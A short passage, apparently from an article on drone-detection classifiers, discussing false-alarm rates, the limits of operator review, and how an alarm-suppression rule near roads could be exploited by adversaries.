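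Operators can examine rejected targets and disagreements between sensors, and would probably notice if a profile's length did not match its label, but they can't review everything. A classifier that mislabels only 0.1% of 8,000 harmless tracks an hour still gives them eight false alarms an hour to investigate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest suppressing alarms where harmless traffic is common, such as near major roads, but warn that adversaries could exploit such rules. A drone that followed the road would then need no perturbation to avoid raising an alarm.
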